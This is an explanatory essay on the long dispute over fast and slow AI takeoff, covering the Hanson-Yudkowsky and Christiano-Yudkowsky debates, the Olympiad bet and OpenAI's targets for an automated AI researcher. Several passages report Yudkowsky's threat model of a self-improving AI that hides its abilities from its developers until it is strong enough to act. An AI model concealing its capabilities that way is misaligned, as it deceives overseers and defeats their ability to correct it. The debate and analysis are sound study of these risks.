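# Did AI labs' targets for an automated AI researcher prove fast-takeoff thinkers right?

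## The dispute over how fast AI would take off, 2008 to 2021

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Did those targets, and what came of them, show that the people who had long expected a short, abrupt takeoff were right?

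Those people make up the fast-takeoff camp, whose view is also called "hard takeoff". Its best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The opposing continuous-takeoff camp, which includes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. But they think each advance will follow a slightly weaker one that has already changed the world. People often call this "slow" or "soft" takeoff, though it may last only years.

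OpenAI's targets bear on the dispute because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation is better at producing the next. In OpenAI's usage, an automated research intern does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated AI researcher delivers larger projects on its own. A lab with either one has AI working on AI, but that doesn't imply a sudden takeoff, and plenty of people believe AI research is being automated without believing takeoff will be sudden.

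Much practical planning depends on how fast takeoff would be. If it is gradual, people will see it coming, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments and companies will have many chances to influence the outcome. If it is sudden, the safety work has to be finished in advance, without trial and error, and whoever runs the first system may decide the outcome alone.

### Good's thesis and the debate of 2008

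The underlying idea is older than either camp. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky took up Good's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report of 2013, and asked what would decide whether the explosion happens. He settled on the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose a mind spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. That buys it more thinking, which it can spend again. If each round brings in more than the one before, ability runs away, and if the rounds keep shrinking it levels off. (Modellers have since put numbers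 on a version of this for AI software, under the name "returns to research".)

One argument in the report explains why Yudkowsky distrusts growth curves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, to continue at its usual rate even after superintelligence. In a half-hypothetical exchange, Yudkowsky asked him whether minds running a million times faster than ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Such minds would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through all the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. In Yudkowsky's view, the year and a half reflected how long the job took human engineers, not a law of nature. The blogger Scott Alexander, who retells the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), adds that thinking is not the only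 input, and that at such speeds the other inputs would limit the speed of progress. That seems right, since a year and a half divided by a million is 47 seconds, which is too short to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky had already argued for an intelligence explosion in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias debating Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts fill most of a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the participants' word for a very rapid climb by an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had roughly human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He thought the whole climb could happen inside one project, leaving it far ahead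 of rivals that had been close behind.

Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which people at many firms built on each other's inventions over decades, and no single day marked the change. He also doubted that intelligence depends on one general principle. He thought a capable system would need a great deal of knowledge and many separate skills, and that no single firm was likely to come up with all of them.

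Hanson's best illustration is a post of 12 November 2008, "Fund UberTool?", in which he asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a company. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process until its costs are lower than anyone else's, and then suddenly expand to take over most industries. Hanson argued that the economy is already full of such loops and that they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in all of history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He thought anyone predicting that an AI project would be the next one owed an explanation of why this loop was special.

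Yudkowsky's explanation, which he was still giving in 2021, was that tool companies improve their tools but not the people who use them. No human has ever been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and run experiments on the copies. An AI could, he argued, so it would improve the inventor as well as the tools.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's LessWrong entry on the debate. They included the transcript in their book, and neither had changed the other's mind much. But they agreed on a lot, including that superintelligence was plausible. When the book came out, a writer at Econlib, an economics site, sided with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way, but wondered why Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

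Hanson's forecast came to look less plausible for a different reason. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. The case for gradual progress therefore needed restating, and in 2018 Christiano, who expected AI to come from machine learning, did so.

### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano's February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" gave the dispute a measurable criterion, which it had lacked. Under this output-doubling test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

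World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. To double in four years it would have to grow about 19% a year, and to double in one year, 100%. So takeoff counts as slow if growth climbs from 3% to 10%, holds near 20% for four years and then jumps to 100%, and as fast if growth stays at 3% until the year it jumps.

The world economy has never grown by 19 per cent a year, and Christiano expected people living through such growth to feel that everything was already going crazy. The word "slow" is therefore misleading. In his scenario, AI has a large effect on the world sooner than in a fast takeoff, because the systems that come before superintelligence are already remaking the economy. Fast-takeoff thinkers imagine a world that looks fairly ordinary until one project pulls far ahead of the others. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that assesses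 his argument, describes his scenario as much faster than any mainstream view.

Yudkowsky thought this wording was a bit of a cheat. "Sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence, whose date is also in dispute. People who expect slow takeoff usually expect the big effects at a later date than he does. He has a point about the wording, but it doesn't affect the test, which concerns only the order of the two doublings.

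The essay's argument rests mainly on two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. The second is that the slightly worse version would have nearly as large an effect. Together they imply that the world will change a great deal, for some years, before superintelligence arrives. Christiano also made the argument in financial terms. If it makes sense to raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it made sense to raise half as much to train one that could only transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

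He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, so it would speed up AI development slightly, then significantly, then radically. He still expected runaway growth eventually, but only after a buildup.

Christiano thought the historical record strongly favoured his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The research group AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and found ten with large, robust jumps, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these numbers don't give a base rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts said no argument it had seen persuaded it that a large jump was more likely for AGI (artificial general intelligence,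 roughly AI with human breadth) than for technologies in general, where the rate is very low. It called the question open. Christiano wasn't certain either, and put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about a third.

### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage in a chat room. He and Christiano then argued directly, and others joined in over the following days. The long, often bad-tempered transcripts are the fullest existing statement of the disagreement.

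Yudkowsky could accept that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he rejected the inference that "it will have nearly as large an effect". A precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. He said that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions, and that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer didn't fly at all. If general intelligence has a similar missing ingredient, which the debate called a "secret sauce", the systems just short of it may look like toys.

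Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the later conversations, gave a good answer on Christiano's behalf. The Wright Flyer had almost no effect on the travel industry. Aircraft mattered decades later, after much investment, and by then they were improving steadily on the measures people paid for, such as the cost of a mile travelled. Cotra compared the first flight to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. If that comparison holds, the inventive leap for this kind of AI has already happened, and what remains is for an industry to scale up. Much of the disagreement was about this point, because Yudkowsky thought the leap that counts was still to come.

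Both sides spent longest on the example of humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Alexander offers a deliberately forced comparison in which AI research since the 1950s corresponds to animal evolution since the Cambrian. On that scale, the seven million years between chimp and human correspond to about one year of AI progress. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so a similar jump in AI would count as a fast takeoff.

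Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimps for doing science or accumulating culture, so it could well have missed a large improvement that was easy to make. AI companies, he argued, would look for such improvements and find them early. Yudkowsky granted that people are trying to build general systems in a way evolution wasn't, but he held that the case still proves that somewhere in the space of possible minds, a small change brings many abilities at once. Christiano's answer gives a reason why the jump might be smaller when someone is looking for it, but it doesn't show that no such small change exists.

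Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron sets off, on average, some number of further neutrons. If that number is 0.999, a reaction started by one neutron dies out after about a thousand neutrons in all, but if it is 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. Similarly, an AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or an hour, and Christiano's claim that the mediocre stage comes first would still be true. Alexander found the analogy hard to apply because neutrons get lost and discoveries don't. An AI that can reliably improve itself at all is already above the threshold, he argued, and the open question is how long each improvement takes. His objection has force because human researchers keep making progress without getting any smarter, so an AI as good as they are would keep making progress too, though it might be slow.

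Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about actual AI systems. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a clear break in trend. Christiano worked through the ratings and conceded more than he had meant to. His best guess was that AlphaZero, its successor, was about ten years ahead of schedule. But he said that hardly anyone had been funding better Go programs, and that the jump came when the work moved from lone programmers to a large lab. He expected few such jumps in an industry with trillions of dollars in it. Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts in 2008, argued that feedback from AI into AI research can produce wild acceleration by itself, and that assuming someone also finds a huge algorithmic shortcut at the same moment requires a "separate, additional miracle".

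Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to forecast from smooth economic curves. He argued that world output combines so many things, with so many bottlenecks, that hardly any invention changes it much. Designing a vaccine takes a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. Even if AI could drive or build excellently, the law would stop it from doing so. He expected growth to stay at perhaps 5% a year until the day a superintelligence, which would need nobody's permission, killed everyone. Christiano replied that much of the economy faces no such legal barriers, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and everything that goes into a data centre. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with hostile aims would do best to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act, so the economic figures would give no warning.

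### Four questions under two labels

The labels "fast" and "slow" each cover opinions on at least four questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether progress is continuous, whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, and how much AI changes the economy beforehand. People who use the labels often shift from one question to another.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about how long takeoff would last than their reputations suggest. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed for a gap between subhuman and superhuman AI of two hours or, if progress resembled the scaling-up of AlphaGo, a couple of years, which was about what Christiano believed. They also agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought it would come years later, while Yudkowsky would not commit to a gap of more than two hours between them.

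A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows one accelerating trend, as world output has over ten thousand years. Alexander later compared such growth, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

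Whether progress is continuous also depends on what is measured. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, roughly continued the existing trend in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, but its abilities were a surprise. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Alexander reprints, noted that nobody could tell from the perplexity figures at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky suspected his opponents of switching between claims about smooth trends in measures like perplexity and claims about abilities. Christiano offered to make forecasts based on gradual progress for whatever Yudkowsky cared about, whether revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, if Yudkowsky would name it.

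Whether one project comes to dominate depends on whether takeoff is continuous, how fast it is, and how far ahead the leader starts. A sudden jump would give a decisive advantage to the project that makes it. A continuous takeoff spreads power among projects only if the followers stay close, and a six-month lead is large when AI ability doubles every few months. So someone can fully agree with Christiano that takeoff will be continuous and still worry about a single winner.

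The output-doubling test directly addresses only the economic question, and it can give odd results on the others. If AI went from human level to superintelligence over three smooth years while regulators kept it out of most industries, world output might not double over four years before it doubled in one. That would count as a fast takeoff under the test, even though Christiano would have been right about the technology.

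### Both camps expected AI to do AI research

Everyone in these exchanges expected AI to contribute to AI research. Christiano said in 2021 that coding assistants would start out poor, improve slightly, and eventually speed up programming very significantly. At some point, he expected, AI would double the speed of the whole field even after accounting for all the real bottlenecks, which people now call an "uplift" of 2x. Another doubling might follow after six months, and another three months after that. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit within two years, so a continuous takeoff would also end in an explosion.

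Yudkowsky's version also has AI working in the lab. In one scenario, which he warned readers not to treat as his only one, a company uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, some of which help build smaller AIs. The company then has the next generation work on its own design. The resulting AI is much better at rebuilding AIs, so the excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and about a generation later it realizes it should hide its abilities. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

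Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would come before and after the automation of research. Christiano expected a long approach in which AI does a growing share of the work and the field visibly speeds up. Yudkowsky expected the partial stages to be brief or not to matter much, with the real change coming after a threshold. Alexander doubted that partial automation was impossible, reasoning that there must be labs where interns do much of the work but still need the brilliant professor for some of the problems. An automated research intern fits that description rather well, and its arrival would support Christiano on the narrow question of whether partial automation is possible. An automated AI researcher would be consistent with either view. Deciding between them would require knowing how much its weaker predecessors had already sped up research and what happened in the months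 after it arrived.

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions that could be checked before any catastrophe, and mostly did not get them. Alexander summarised their views by saying that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die, and the two worlds look alike until then. Yudkowsky replied that they would both expect existing trends to continue for the next few years, so they would find little to bet on. After some months they found one question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did.

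The table sets out their positions as of 2021, with Yudkowsky and Christiano standing for their camps.

| Question | Fast-takeoff camp (Yudkowsky) | Continuous-takeoff camp (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|
| How long does takeoff last? | Hours to a few years. Declined to commit within that range. | Probably years, with doublings of ability that start at about a year and get shorter. |
| Is progress continuous? | Not in the abilities that matter, though some smooth curve may run underneath. | Yes, on any measure that many people are paying to improve. |
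| Does one project leave the rest behind? | Yes, the first to cross the threshold. | Unlikely to come from nowhere, because the leader competes with a huge industry. |
| Does world output double in four years before it doubles in one? | No. | Yes, with about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. |
| How much money goes into AI beforehand? | Called trillions a year "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, plausibly trillions. |
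| Does AI do AI research before superintelligence? | Yes, but the partial stages may be short and unimpressive. | Yes, gradually, with a measurable rise in the pace of the field. |
| How do coding assistants develop? | Declined to commit. Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him. | Steady improvement from a weak start, with revenue doubling about every year. |
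| Does the world get clear warning? | Not necessarily. Regulation and deceptive AI could both hide the signs. | Yes, life already feels crazy by then. |
| Does an AI win the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Unlikely, but more likely than Christiano thought. | Unlikely. |

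## Early attempts to declare a winner, 2022 to September 2025

People in both camps were already judging whose predictions were holding up before any lab had announced a date for an automated researcher. They made one formal bet, had one argument about revenue, and wrote some long comment threads on LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place. These exchanges help in judging what people said after October 2025, because a reply that sounds like a new excuse may be one that somebody had been giving for years.

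### The Olympiad bet

The bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest for school students with six problems. The terms came out of talks between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November 2021, and Christiano wrote them up the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal, under the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

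Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. A standard scoring rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's (16/8 = 2), while four years without one would raise Christiano's by about a tenth (92/84 ≈ 1.1). One commenter thought doubling was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably change their views very little.

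He also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on who puts in the engineering effort than on smooth scaling. If AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would raise it by less. He didn't think the bet tested his main claims, because those are about crowded, well-funded fields and few people had worked on automated theorem proving.

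In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal-level result from an experimental reasoning model. Willison reproduces the statement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked on the 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It scored 35 points out of 42. Christiano had posted his conditions for conceding under a prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They included giving no partial credit and not letting a company report the best of a hundred attempts. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

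Yudkowsky won, although giving something a 16% chance is hardly predicting it. The result's bearing on takeoff is less clear. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the result was an incremental step. AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems, and the new ones mainly did so more reliably. They failed the one hard problem that year, but it was exceptionally hard, so the failure rules out only extremely rapid progress. If Epoch is right, Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but the gold medal is weak evidence that the improvement came in a jump. The result also matches the case for which he had promised the smaller update.

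In 2021, Christiano first guessed that a gold medal was "significantly more than 5 years away", then raised his odds of an earlier one the same week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. In a post-mortem written shortly before the result, he said he thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. But he added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

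A bet on economic growth would have tested the dispute more directly. Yudkowsky had said that a four-year doubling of the world economy looked more likely in Christiano's universe than in his own. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided that automation was the cause. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

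### Christiano's argument from revenue

In early 2023 Christiano tried to score the dispute without a bet. Nearly everyone involved expects explosive growth eventually, so he asked how much money general AI systems would make before it begins. On the slow view they would first reach tens of trillions of dollars a year, and on the fast view some smaller amount. He didn't know exactly how much smaller, so he supposed it could be anything from $10 million a year (ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion (just short of the slow view), with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely.

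He guessed that large, general deep learning systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023, which uses up two of the six steps. If the fast view were true, the chance of takeoff before that point was one in three, leaving a two-in-three chance of reaching $1 billion without one. If the slow view were true, reaching $1 billion without a takeoff was practically certain. Reaching it without a takeoff should therefore multiply everyone's odds on slow takeoff by 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5. The table continues his calculation for someone who starts undecided.

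| Yearly AI revenue reached with no takeoff | Steps used up | Odds on slow takeoff multiply by | Chance of slow takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 of 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 3 of 6 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 4 of 6 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5 of 6 | 6 | 86% |

Christiano complained that fast-takeoff proponents were "not owning the predictions of their view", and said Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him. As far as he could tell, their view allowed anything to happen until right at the end. If so, each tenfold rise in revenue without anything sudden happening should count slightly against it. He admitted that no revenue figure could count in favour of fast takeoff, but didn't think this made the method unfair. If Alice thinks the world will end on a certain date and Bob thinks it could end at any time before then, every day the world doesn't end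 counts against Bob.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is probable, objected to having a prediction attributed to him. He said that because he doesn't regard language models as early versions of AGI, his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much revenue they would generate, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that it has to imply something. If systems short of AGI transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff, so anyone who expects a fast one must think the impact of those systems will level off before then. Byrnes suggested they might level off at about the importance of the internet or the printing press. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion, and Byrnes said he would have to think about it.

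Christiano seems right about the logic, but Byrnes had a better objection, to the bottom of the range. He put the translation industry alone at about $60 billion a year, and people have known for decades that software could do some of that work. So it would have been unreasonable to predict that AI revenue would stall below $1 billion. If the range starts at $10 billion instead, it has three steps, and AI revenue had not passed any of them in 2023. Reaching $100 billion would then multiply the odds by 1.5, where Christiano's range gives 3. The direction of the update is the same either way, but its size depends heavily on a range that Christiano chose for his opponents. Yudkowsky had named a ceiling of sorts in 2021, when he said his model more or less prohibited AI revenues in the trillions. Reaching $100 billion is therefore only a weak test of his model, and a strong test would require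 revenue of a few trillion.

### September 2024: has slow takeoff already won?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought (CoT) before answering. It did better the longer it thought. Logan Zoellner argued in *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* that this makes surprises less likely, because developers can give today's model a hundred times the usual computing power on a question to preview what its successor will do with far less. Commenters pointed out that no amount of thinking time would get GPT-2 through a hard mathematics contest. They also worried that models of the current kind, run with a lot of computing power, might discover a much more efficient kind whose abilities the preview would not have shown.

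The exchange that people remember began when Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, complained that "slow takeoff" was a terrible name for something that might come sooner than fast takeoff. Zoellner thought the name hardly mattered any more, because slow takeoff had largely won the debate.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he was disagreeing "probably for the thousandth time." Nobody had expected fast, discontinuous progress, he said, until AI could do AI research and improve itself. The smoothness so far had mildly surprised him, but he said most of the historical debate had been about something else. He offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central predictions would fail, and quoted the output-doubling test as the one he meant. If he meant to give those odds, he thought a fast takeoff by that test was at least two-thirds likely, while Christiano had said about a third. He argued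 that AI's capabilities were growing much faster than the economic value it produced, and he expected automated research to widen the gap.

Zoellner answered that AI was already doing AI research. It helped design chips, wrote code and generated synthetic data, meaning text made by one model to train another. He guessed that AI was automating closer to 20% than 1% of his own work, and he couldn't imagine a magical threshold between 99.99% and 100% at which everything suddenly takes off. Habryka granted that a tiny bit of this was happening, but he thought the chip-design results were overstated and that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much research AI does. He said it was all a matter of degree, but he would be surprised if the world economy doubled even once before growth became much faster, probably because humans were no longer involved.

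Another participant took a middle position, saying that the speed of recursive self-improvement was still unknown, but that the world already differed from the one most people had pictured in 2010 because AI would clearly be widespread before self-improvement began. This commenter estimated the speedup from coding assistants before o1 at perhaps 5% or 10%, and expected more meaningful AI-driven research within a year or so. The comment came a year before OpenAI published its targets, when some people already expected AI to start automating AI research soon but disagreed about what would follow.

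### September 2025: two scorecards and an objection

A year later Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research and once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote a post about a chart of intelligence that Yudkowsky had long used. It shows the village idiot and Einstein almost level, with a vast space above them. Yudkowsky had replied to someone who called the chart completely wrong, agreeing that he had underestimated the distance between the two but adding that he had won the one clear bet his peers made against him on the subject. Shlegeris had thought of the chart as the most obvious case of Yudkowsky being "super wrong", and wanted to know what else the admission changed.

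One commenter objected that the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him there was no need to take it back, and admitted he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

Another commenter reread part of the 2021 debate and gave a quick verdict that Christiano was mildly ahead, because he had predicted more revenue, investment and impact before AGI, and smoother improvement in coding. Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet. The commenter found the debate hard to score, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

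The most serious objection was that it was too early to declare a winner. Christiano's test is about doublings of world output, none had happened, and AI had had no visible effect on output. Takeoff in his sense had therefore not begun, and nobody could know whether it would be slow. Someone replied that it had begun, since AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. The objector pointed out that this reply was a problem for Christiano, because he had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that was already going crazy, and the world of 2025 wasn't. If takeoff had started, or if superintelligence was only a couple of years away, it looked more like what Christiano would call fast.

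Thane Ruthenis tried to save the chart. He suggested that language models had quickly reached roughly human level because they learn from human writing, and had then slowed drastically because good data on how very clever people think is much harder to collect. A true AGI wouldn't have this limitation, so he still expected it to follow the chart. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, disagreed that progress had slowed. He said performance had kept rising steadily as developers added computing power, on every measure he thought relevant. Ruthenis may be right about true AGI, but he no longer applies the chart to existing systems, so their progress can't count against it.

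### Was Habryka's point a retreat?

Habryka's argument is convenient for his side, since it means the fast-takeoff camp need not explain several years of fairly smooth progress. The older texts partly support him. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) places the discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory the way human researchers do, which is almost exactly the threshold Habryka used sixteen years later. In the transcripts of his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky likewise says that his more confident claims are about what happens after AI has left "the metaphorical atmosphere".

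But self-improvement was never his only reason for expecting jumps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his posts from 2008, is about sources of discontinuity that need no AI researcher. One is the cascade, in which each improvement opens the way to the next, and his example is the hominid brain. When he attacked Christiano's essay in 2021, recursive self-improvement came third in his list of objections, after the points that precursors can have most of the technology but little of the impact and that the world has thresholds. For instance, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

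Yudkowsky also expected uneven progress before takeoff. In 2021 he predicted various jumps in the ability of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, and he wrote of "sharp jagged rapidly-generalizing things" that would refute slow-takeoff arguments before the world ended. Christiano expected steady improvement instead. These predictions are loose, but they concern the years before AI can do AI research, so Habryka's point doesn't apply to them.

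*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Shlegeris remembered hearing something similar when he worked at the institute. As he understood it then, AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months, and he thought many of the institute's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. If he remembers correctly, that version of fast takeoff had already failed by 2025, because AI had been doing useful intellectual work for years.

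Habryka was therefore right about when the sharpest change was supposed to come, but wrong to suggest that nobody had predicted any earlier abrupt change. He tied the discontinuity to AI that can do AI research, so a lab that builds such a system would test his view. However, "competent enough" has no agreed threshold. In 2024 he and Zoellner couldn't agree on whether AI was already doing AI research in any sense that mattered. Without an agreed threshold, a believer in fast takeoff can always say that AI hasn't reached it yet.

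## The dated targets and what they promised

By the time Habryka and Zoellner argued in 2024 about what counts as AI doing AI research, OpenAI had already set one deadline that depended on AI doing such research. In July 2023 it formed a team and gave it four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what people intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and have it help with the rest of the problem.

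The four years were for solving the whole problem, so the automated researcher would have had to arrive well before July 2027, though OpenAI gave no separate date for it. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It admitted that it might not succeed, and it set itself the demanding test of convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem.

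The plan lasted less than a year, so nobody found out whether its four-year deadline was realistic. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power.

In the same period, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the writer Nate Silver that self-improving AI was "really scary" and that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it, according to a passage from Silver's book *On the Edge* quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*. That is consistent with the 2023 plan only if an automated alignment researcher is different from an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that one system could be both.

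Altman's tone had changed by June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that AI was already helping people do AI research faster and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He said it wasn't the same as an AI updating its own code without help, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that he meant researchers using AI as a tool. He imagined doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month, but didn't say when this would happen.

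Altman opens the essay by saying that takeoff has started, which sounds like Yudkowsky. But he describes the path as "one smooth curve" and expects the singularity to happen bit by bit, which is much closer to Christiano's view.

### The livestream of 28 October 2025

The automated researcher was a public aim before it had a target date. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed it in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

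OpenAI gave the dates a month later, in its livestream of 28 October 2025. Pachocki said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. He measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can do. He put the current figure at about five hours, citing contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He expected it to keep rising quickly, as algorithms improved and models used far more computing power while working on a question. He thought people should be willing to use entire data centres for a problem that really matters.

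He said that by September 2026 OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", which would use a lot of computing power. By March 2028 it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher, which he also described as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

Neither man sounded certain. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong. Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before", and called both milestones "plausible". Something plausible can still be unlikely, and neither man gave a probability. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a recap on X in which Altman described the dates as aims that the company might "totally fail" to meet. He added that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs,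 the chips used for AI. Some of this caution was missing by the summer of 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, was reporting that OpenAI "expects" to have both systems on schedule.

When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki said that OpenAI had once thought of it as a single point with a before and an after, but had come to see it as more continuous. Machines had beaten people at chess and Go, then learned to converse and solve mathematics problems. He said each of these had once looked like an obvious milestone on the way to AGI, but now seemed only a rough sign of how many years remained. Altman added that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to define a true automated AI researcher and say that OpenAI intended to have one by March 2028 than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

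He was right that arguments about AGI rarely settle anything, but talking about an automated researcher instead only helps if people can tell when one has arrived. On the livestream, Altman and Pachocki described each system in about a sentence. They didn't say how large a "larger" project is or how much acceleration is "meaningful", and they named no test or outside judge.

### How the definitions changed

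In March 2026, OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the automated researcher would be its "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). According to The Decoder's account of the interview, Pachocki described the intern as a system you can delegate tasks to that would take a person a few days.

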